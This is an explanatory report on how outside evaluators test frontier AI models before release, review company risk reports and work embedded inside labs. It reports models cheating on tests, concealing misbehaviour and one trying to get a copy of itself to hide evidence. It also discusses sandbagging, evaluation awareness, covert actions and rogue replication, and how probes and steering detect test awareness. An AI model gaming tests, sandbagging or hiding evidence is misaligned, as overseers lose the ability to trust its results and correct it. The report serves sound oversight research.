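# How external evaluators work with AI labs: pre-release testing, outside review of internal tests, and embedded evaluators

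## What is an external evaluator meant to add?

An external evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that assesses the company's models, tests or safety practices. The practice is young. In March 2023 a team called ARC Evals reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team became the nonprofit METR that December and now has staff working inside both companies.

Outside evaluators have a role because a company knows far more about its models than anyone else does. Its staff know what data went into a model, how it behaved during training and what went wrong in early internal use. Everyone else sees the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish. The company also competes for customers, so it has reason to describe the model favourably even if nobody there means to mislead. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier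 AI Auditing*, readers of public documents can rarely find out the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They describe companies that assess their own models as "checking their own homework", a method with a mixed record in other industries.

More publication would help, but only up to a point. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives two reasons for holding material back. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are fair. The trouble is that a reader who cannot see the missing material also cannot tell whether the reason applies to it. Financial auditors deal with the same problem by examining confidential records and publishing a conclusion, and Brundage and colleagues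 want something similar for AI. (Several of the co-authors work at evaluators that would get more business if companies agreed.)

External evaluators are meant to add assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence that someone other than the claimant has checked. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance.

### From a test to a release decision

A model evaluation is a test in which someone writes a set of tasks or questions, runs the model on them and scores the results. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do. A safety evaluation, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines it, measures the model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A model may know how to break into a computer network and still refuse to do it, so the two kinds of evaluation can give quite different results for the same model.

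Evaluators use dangerous-capability tests to look for abilities that could lead to severe harm. One is doing AI research without human help, which could make the development of stronger models too fast for people to supervise. METR looks for early signs of this ability with a set of software tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, has the model attempt the tasks, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon.

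METR (2026) ran this test in June on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trouble estimating the model's time horizon because it often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

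METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI itself had supplied.

The test also revealed a problem that affects the whole field. OpenAI had given METR the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that companies often summarise or hide from ordinary users. METR observed the model reasoning about the test environment. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

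Companies use results like these to make a decision in two stages, according to a report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. Testers first assess whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

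The evidence then appears in a system card, a risk report, or both. A system card accompanies a model and describes how the company tested it. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, Anthropic cites its test results as the basis for releasing the model under the AI Safety Level 3 Standard, one of the company's graded sets of protections. A risk report is a company's own argument about how dangerous its models are and why. It can also cover internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release.

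### Expertise, verification and public information

Outsiders can contribute three different things here, and a company can accept one of them without the others.

Expertise is the easiest contribution to accept. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure the ability to make a weapon or only a good grasp of microbiology, and a machine-learning engineer is poorly placed to tell which. The Frontier Model Forum says outside help is particularly useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack both the data and the people. It calls this function "supplementation". An outsider in this role works much like a contractor, designing or running a test that the company wanted anyway and giving the company the result.

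Verification means checking whether the company's claims are true, or at least whether its evidence supports them. The Forum divides this work into confirmation and robustness assessment. In confirmation, the outsider keeps to the company's own approach and re-runs its tests, examines their design, or checks the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. In robustness assessment, the outsider chooses its own methods, which may include trying to break the model's safeguards as an attacker would.

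An external evaluator who checks a lab's conclusion may find it poorly supported. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR's finding was about the argument, so Anthropic's conclusion could still have been correct, and the review does not prove that there was danger.

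Informing the public is a separate contribution from helping the company, because an outsider can give a company excellent criticism that nobody else ever sees. The Forum's three functions are confirmation, robustness and supplementation. They do not include informing the public, although the Forum does mention building the confidence of "stakeholders". The evaluators treat informing the public as much more central. METR, for example, says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about AI capabilities and risks.

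In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says nobody should regard its early pilot work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work, METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release. The pilots therefore gave the public very little to rely on, even if the companies gained expertise from them.

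Publication has since become normal, but the company usually keeps some power over the text. Evaluators have responded with the redaction summary statement, a public note on whether the company removed material and whether that material mattered to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with one. In it, METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but METR has less reason than the companies to slant the answer.

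### Three arrangements

In a pre-deployment evaluation, an outsider tests a model before the company releases it to the public. The company provides a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training. Access may be black-box, where the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, or white-box, where it can also inspect or alter the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers learned in training) and activations (the values computed as the model runs). According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. This arrangement has the advantage that the evaluator produces its own evidence, but the evaluator learns much less about how the model came to behave as it does or how the company uses it.

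In an external review, the company runs the tests and writes up its argument, and an outsider criticises the tests, the methods or the argument. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it the unredacted text and other materials. A reviewer with this access can examine the whole argument, including parts that the public will never read. But the company produced the underlying evidence, and a reviewer who has only documents may not notice what the company left out.

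An embedded evaluator has staff who work inside the company for weeks or months and use its internal systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people who observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to employees. This is usually called employee-like access, meaning access to systems, data and staff close to what the company's own risk assessors have. It makes two further kinds of work practical. A training-run assessment examines how the company trained a model, including the intermediate checkpoints, the training data and the reward signals used to reinforce the model's behaviour. An entity-based assessment covers the whole company at set intervals, rather than one model at its release.

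| Arrangement | Who runs the tests | Who sees the evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | The evaluator | The evaluator sees its own results and whatever the company adds; the public usually gets a summary | Before release, often shortly before |
| External review | The company | The reviewer sees the company's case, sometimes unredacted; the public gets the version cleared for release | Once the company has tests or a draft report to show |
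| Embedded evaluation | The evaluator, the company or both | The embedded team sees internal systems and records within agreed limits; the public gets what the team may publish | Over weeks or months, including during training and internal deployment |

Evaluators described as "embedded" can differ in how much they get to see. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. At OpenAI, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee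 level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers.

### Who the evaluators are

Six organisations come up most often in this field:

- METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It runs mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it does accept free use of their models.
- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as an AI covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend.
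- SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster. Anthropic lists it among its current evaluators.
- Transluce builds tools for analysing how AI agents behave. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
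- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that researches and tests advanced models. It is also one of METR's funders.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, works with companies on voluntary testing, with a focus on national security.

New organisations are starting to work as external evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, and Anthropic has brought in the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can currently do rigorous and secure assessments.

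Those few mostly work where a developer has invited them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR marks twelve of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which published the weights for anyone to download. Evaluators can also test a closed model without the developer's help once it is on sale, but they need the developer's permission to test it before release.

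## What happens when an outsider tests a model before release?

An outsider who wants to test an unreleased model first signs a contract with the company that built it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI must approve in writing anything they want to publish. Anything they discover by using an unreleased version of a model is confidential. Under that wording, findings about an early version could stay confidential even after the finished model is released. OpenAI offers all its testers compensation, in money or free use of its models, and says it never depends on the results. Some, including METR, decline the money.

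### From the contract to the published result

Evaluators can do much of the work before the model arrives. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designs and approves its experiments in advance, and even drafts the results report, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It calls this preregistration. The plan covers the risk in question, the tasks, the scoring and the kinds of claim the results could support. Staff leave the final prompts open because they have to adjust them to the model. Preregistration saves time when a launch is close, and it makes it harder to discount a worrying score afterwards.

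The company then supplies a checkpoint, normally through an API, a connection that lets the evaluator's software send prompts to a model running on the company's computers. The version meant for release refuses many dangerous requests, which makes it harder to find out what the model knows. AISI therefore asks for both that version and a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request. OpenAI has let biology and cybersecurity testers use its models both with and without safety measures. AISI also wants regular technical discussions with the company's own testers, who have the most experience getting good work out of the model.

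Next, the evaluator sets up its tools. To act as an agent, a model needs a scaffold (also called a harness), software that lets it run commands, open files and see the results. A model may do worse in a scaffold it did not train with, so a poor choice of scaffold can make it look weaker than it is. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

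The evaluator now tries to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. AISI rewrites prompts, adjusts settings such as the randomness of the output, improves the scaffold, tries to break the safeguards, and sometimes trains the model further on the kind of task in question. It does this on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, since tuning and scoring on the same tasks would exaggerate the model's ability. Underestimating that ability is the more common danger. AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might.

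AISI runs its tests in tiers, and a surprising result in a cheap tier triggers a more expensive one:

- Light tests are automated. They include question sets that another AI model grades, and "capture the flag" exercises in which an agent must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard tests add manual work, such as tailored elicitation, new attack strategies and some probing by experts. They take one to two weeks.
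- Elevated tests include full red teaming, in which experts spend time trying to get harmful help out of the model or get past its safeguards. They can also include uplift studies, which measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. These tests can take several weeks.

AISI described these tiers as an ideal that it was still working towards.

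A score means little until someone has checked how the model got it, so evaluators read the transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did) to look for broken tools, misread instructions and cheating. They also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it has recognised a test. Reading the model's chain of thought helps a great deal in detecting sandbagging, because a model that fails on purpose may otherwise look just like one that cannot do the task.

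Finally, the evaluator gives the company its preliminary findings and writes them up. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From the first pilots to GPT-5

Little of this procedure existed when ARC Evals, now METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023. OpenAI had started recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. Most of that work was red teaming, in which each person explores the model for a few hours. ARC Evals tried to get closer to a measurement by using prepared tasks to test what a model could do on its own.

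The pilots did not become routine. As of May 2024, METR appeared to have had no pre-release access to models since the first half of 2023, although many people in AI safety assumed it had such access regularly. Google DeepMind was the main exception. It had given the UK institute limited early access and let a mix of academics, civil-society groups and companies test Gemini 1.5 Pro, some of them for only one to three days a week.

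Governments helped revive outside testing before release. The UK institute began building its testing team in November 2023 and signed an agreement with its US counterpart to work towards joint tests. Within about a year, the UK institute had published results on four large language models and carried out several pre-deployment tests.

METR was testing unreleased models again by September 2024, but with little time. The blogger miclchen collected the testing times that companies and evaluators had made public in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking its answers. According to the post, METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview and seven with an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5.

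The outside testing of GPT-5 was a more serious attempt. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Other outside evaluators tested the model's skill at hacking, planning laboratory work and deceiving its overseers.

METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". An evaluator who reads a model's chain of thought for signs of sandbagging assumes that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. That assumption could fail if the company had trained the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning. The evaluator could not easily detect this, and only the company can say how it trained the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also had an AI system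 review GPT-5's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating, and it helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

The checklist improved the evaluation but made it less independent, because METR's conclusion now rested partly on statements it could not check itself. Written answers to specific questions still have some value, since a company that gives a false one has clearly lied to a named organisation.

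### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, along with the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR's summary does not give the length of the evaluation in days.

METR found more cheating in the model than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. METR thinks the rate of cheating depends on the wording of prompts and tasks as well as on the model.

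METR's time-horizon estimates for the model were so far apart because of the cheating. When METR threw out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, which it needed to tell whether the model could manage 10 hours of work or 70.

METR focused more on what the model could do than on its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. But METR's own observations, and incidents that OpenAI shared, showed that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because a company that notices small misbehaviour might also notice something worse. I would be cautious about relying on this argument, because it works best for fairly open misbehaviour.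 METR itself said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less. Such a model might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR said a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September to learn whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

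Testing the model can help with the first of these but provides much less evidence about the second, which depends on how Anthropic's staff worked over the previous months.

METR also said that its evaluation did not aim to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers, and that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing was consistent with this. That may well be true, but "consistent with" is a weak claim, and a reader could easily mistake it for an outsider's approval of Anthropic's decision. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions testing by METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, just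 before reporting the model's record score on Anthropic's own alignment test, but METR's work does not support that score.

### When the evaluator's own tests run out

Evaluators now have trouble building tasks that are hard enough. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, although it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended research task. METR said it would need more hard tasks to find the upper bound through testing alone. It instead used the general trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting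 several weeks.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks how AI affects the company's research. METR had API access for 10 business days and could see the model's reasoning, but it used its own tests only to complement the other evidence.

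I think this was sensible, because METR can probably learn more from a broad set of company results than from a few tasks that the model can nearly always solve. But it meant METR was now largely interpreting Anthropic's evidence instead of producing its own.

METR's pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 was out of date before it was published. METR (2026) wrote down its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November. It thought the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on the NanoGPT task and information from Anthropic. By publication, METR had finished a separate assessment inside Anthropic with much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its broader view.

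### Government tests

Government testers can use knowledge that private evaluators rarely have, such as intelligence about weapons and the people who might try to build them. Their tests have often been short. According to miclchen, AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. It had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week with each of the Opus models. Its work on Opus 4.6 included red teaming, which Anthropic reported among the biological risk results in the system card.

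In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists CAISI among the outside testers for both biology and cybersecurity. AISI and the private company Irregular also tested the model's cybersecurity abilities.

A government can also affect a launch without publishing a test result. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the June launch. The government asked OpenAI to start with a limited release, so OpenAI first offered the models to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI presents this as part of its ongoing engagement with the government. We can't conclude from the request alone that officials had found a particular danger.

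AISI, a government evaluator, gives each major company and each pre-deployment test a code name, and limits information to staff who need it. It also wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its prompts, since the logs would reveal the test questions. AISI reports its findings to the developer but does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science too immature.

### What a short testing window costs

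Few companies publish how long outsiders had access to a model, so the known cases may not be typical. The table combines miclchen's figures with METR's for September 2026.

| Model | Date | Tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
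| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
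| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most serious risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, states that 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems. Anthropic's figure is half that, at 10 business days.

More computers can make up for some of the lost time, because an evaluator can run hundreds of attempts at once. They speed up the work between runs much less, since someone still has to notice that the model failed because of a clumsy prompt, fix the prompt and try again. A short window therefore makes reassuring results especially unreliable. If a model builds a working exploit on the second day, the evaluator has shown that it can, but a week of failures may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the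 evaluator needed another week to find the right scaffold.

Short testing windows also rule out some kinds of test. AISI can run its light tests in a few days, but it warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. The expert red teaming and uplift studies that would support stronger claims can take several weeks.

Apollo Research had little time to test Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, with the launch due on 5 February. Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments, and it declined to give any formal assessment. Declining was probably more useful to readers than giving a weak result.

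The timing of a bad result also limits how the company can respond. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-5 six days before release. Six days is enough time to postpone a launch or tighten a filter, but not much time to retrain a model and test it again.

### Why companies resist longer tests

Companies have a strong commercial reason to keep the testing period short. The final checkpoint is often ready only shortly before the planned launch, so testing it for longer delays the launch, and a competitor may release something better in the meantime.

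Outside testing also takes staff time. Anthropic said its early work with METR required significant science and engineering support. Staff have to keep an unreleased model running reliably for outsiders, control who can use it and answer questions. I expect this work to take less time with practice, because a company can reuse most of the arrangements for its next model. Secrecy is a harder problem, because every extra week of testing gives more people more time to leak something.

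A company may also believe that its own staff are better at drawing out a model's abilities, so an outsider would add little but delay. The company may be right about expertise, but that doesn't answer the argument for having an outsider verify the results.

These objections are valid, but companies can sometimes give evaluators more than a week. OpenAI gave METR three weeks to test GPT-5.

### Testing an earlier, similar model

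AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model that is available earlier and is similar enough to the model the company will release. The evaluator could then spend months testing the proxy and use the final days before release to check that nothing important had changed.

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It had already concluded from its GPT-5 evaluation that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create serious risks, either by automating AI research or through "rogue replication", where a model copies itself and operates outside human control. So METR checked whether the new model was a small improvement, and concluded that it was. It saw no change relevant to these risks in the model's architecture, training incentives, or available tools and permissions. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to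 350 minutes, which was in line with the existing trend. METR had preliminary findings 10 days after receiving the first checkpoint.

The weakness is that, according to AISI, nobody has yet worked out how to define "similar" precisely, or how to validate results that carry over from one model to another. Two models can have the same architecture and behave differently because the company rewarded different things late in training. An outsider with API access cannot see those rewards and has to rely on the company's account of them, as METR relied on OpenAI's assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

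Small changes also add up, so if each new model only has to resemble the one before it, the tenth may have little in common with the one the evaluator studied properly. A quick test of the final version will probably catch a large jump in capability. I am less confident that it would catch a new tendency to deceive, particularly in a model that can tell when someone is testing it.

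## How much access does an evaluator need, and how is it kept secure?

More testing time would only partly solve this problem, because an evaluator using an API sees only what the model writes. The evaluator's conclusions also depend on whether it can look inside the model and on what the company tells it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about the model and time as three separate dimensions. It proposes a shared vocabulary for them, partly because the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

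### Three dimensions and three levels

An evaluator's access to a model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box, from least to most access. Charnock and colleagues define black-box access fairly broadly. It can include earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought, and a switch for the filters that screen prompts and answers, because the evaluator still only sends and reads text. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the numbers behind the output and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the evaluator chooses. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change the activations, see the gradients (which show how a small change inside the model would affect its output) and train the model towards an objective the evaluator chooses.

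Information about the model covers its training data, the set-up in which the company deploys it, the company's own tests, and its safeguards. A company can share more or less about each. For its own tests, it might only assure the evaluator that nothing in them contradicted the evaluator's findings, as OpenAI once did for METR. It could go further and describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts.

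Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a helpful-only version and the chain of thought | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, assurances about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
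| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each word | Settings used in deployment, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box, including activations and gradients | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Large jumps where the release decision depends on the results |

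Even the lowest access level would give evaluators more time than they usually get. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today without much risk to security. AL3 is more experimental, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model (one whose weights the company keeps private).

People don't yet use these labels consistently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopted the three levels four months later, but it puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. A company that reports "AL1 access" could therefore mean access with or without these two items, so an itemised list of what the evaluator received is more informative.

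A company can only partly make up for limits on one dimension of access by giving more of another. Better access to the model can save time, because the evaluator needs fewer samples. But an evaluator with only four days can't make much use of a thousand pages of documentation. Some problems, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger), are very hard to find from outside, even for an evaluator who has seen all the training data.

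### What each kind of access adds

Some evaluators test models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further by giving UK and US government testers several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses, so the testers could target those weaknesses instead of guessing where they were.

Access to log-probabilities, which show how likely a model is to produce each word, helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can instead write out the dangerous answer, look up the probability of each successive word, and multiply these to get the probability of the whole answer. This works only for that exact wording, and the model could express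 the same thing in many other ways, so the evaluator still needs samples.

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. It matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves.

Training records help show how far an evaluator can trust the rest of the evidence. A written assurance about training, like the ones OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5, can be sincere but wrong. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it found that faulty configurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the chain of thought, which it works hard to avoid. Before that discovery, an Anthropic employee filling in a questionnaire in good faith could have given the wrong answer, but someone with access to the records would have had a chance to notice the problem.

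Interviews with staff help the evaluator learn things nobody wrote down, such as which results worried people or which tests they no longer trust. They also help the evaluator decide which records to ask for. But the company usually chooses who is interviewed, and those people may not know about any problems themselves.

### A model that fails on purpose

Suppose a model can find serious flaws in software. It has inferred that a high score on a hacking test would lead the company to restrict it, so it gives wrong answers on purpose and solves only 10 of 100 tasks.

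A black-box tester has no good way to tell whether a model is deliberately failing tasks or is unable to do them. The tester can reword the prompts and improve the scaffold, and might become suspicious if the model fails easy tasks while solving harder ones. Testing a helpful-only version may make no difference, because the model isn't refusing anything.

A tester who also reads the chain of thought might find passages where the model mentions the test and decides to fail it. Even a few of these would show the score is too low, though not by how much. Finding none is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have decided to fail without writing it down.

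With grey-box access, the tester could fine-tune the model on 50 solved tasks and then test it on 100 different ones. If the model now solves 60, it probably already had the ability, since 50 examples are unlikely to have taught it so much.

A white-box tester can look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. In a simple version of the method, the tester records the model's activations on prompts that are obviously tests and on ordinary prompts, then averages each set. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction *v* in the space of activations. For any new prompt with activations *h*, the product *h·v* gives a rough score for how test-like the prompt is to the model. Researchers call this kind of detector a probe. The tester can then remove the signal by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h·v*)*v* and run the tasks again. Changing activations in this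 way is called steering. If the steered model solves more tasks than before, recognition of the test was probably lowering its score.

The same model might also behave well only because it has detected a test. A black-box tester is in a worse position here, because everyone hoped to see good behaviour and has little reason to look further. Fine-tuning also helps less, because if a model misbehaves after the tester trains it on examples of misconduct, the training may have caused the misconduct. The tester therefore has to rely more on the chain of thought and the activations.

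### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing research institute AVERI, argues that evaluators must now assume evaluation awareness is present in every test and affects the results. It asks for access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also asks for "access parity", which means that if a company uses a method such as steering in its own safety tests, outside evaluators should be able to use an equivalent. Apollo Research would benefit commercially from this access, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

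Its best evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from o3's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that awareness of the test changed the model's behaviour, because the researchers altered the reasoning themselves.

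This experiment is weaker evidence for white-box access, because the researchers edited text, which takes more than an ordinary API but does not require reading activations. o3 still acted covertly in 18.6% of cases with the test-aware reasoning inserted, so an evaluator with less access would have found the problem but underestimated it.

The case for giving evaluators access to activations rests mainly on Anthropic's analyses of its own models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview showed evaluation awareness in its written reasoning 0.8% of the time, and signs of awareness that it had not written down 6.5% of the time. If the tools were accurate, someone who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of the evaluation awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals for evaluation awareness in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour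 increased somewhat.

But the tools may have been wrong. A probe detects whatever separates its two sets of example prompts. If the test prompts were also tidier or more dramatic than the ordinary ones, the probe may partly be detecting tidiness or drama. Anthropic also used tools that translate activations into words. These can produce plausible but false descriptions, and nobody has an independent record of what the model had recognised to check them against. Steering has a similar problem. Removing a direction might make a model less cautious in general, in which case the extra misbehaviour would be weak evidence of how the model acts outside tests. An evaluator can partly control for this by removing random directions of the same size and comparing the results.

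Apollo Research also argues that signals in a model's activations are harder to suppress through training than signals in its output. This is plausible, but the post cites no experiment to support it. It would probably stop being true if a company trained a model against the probe that evaluators use.

These limits make a clean result from a white-box test much less informative than a bad one, but they don't show that evaluators can do without such tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI put several models into simulated scenarios where a model could attack uninvolved people to complete a cybersecurity task. They could read every model's full chain of thought, but they still had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They could detect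 the problem by reading the model's reasoning, but they couldn't correct for it.

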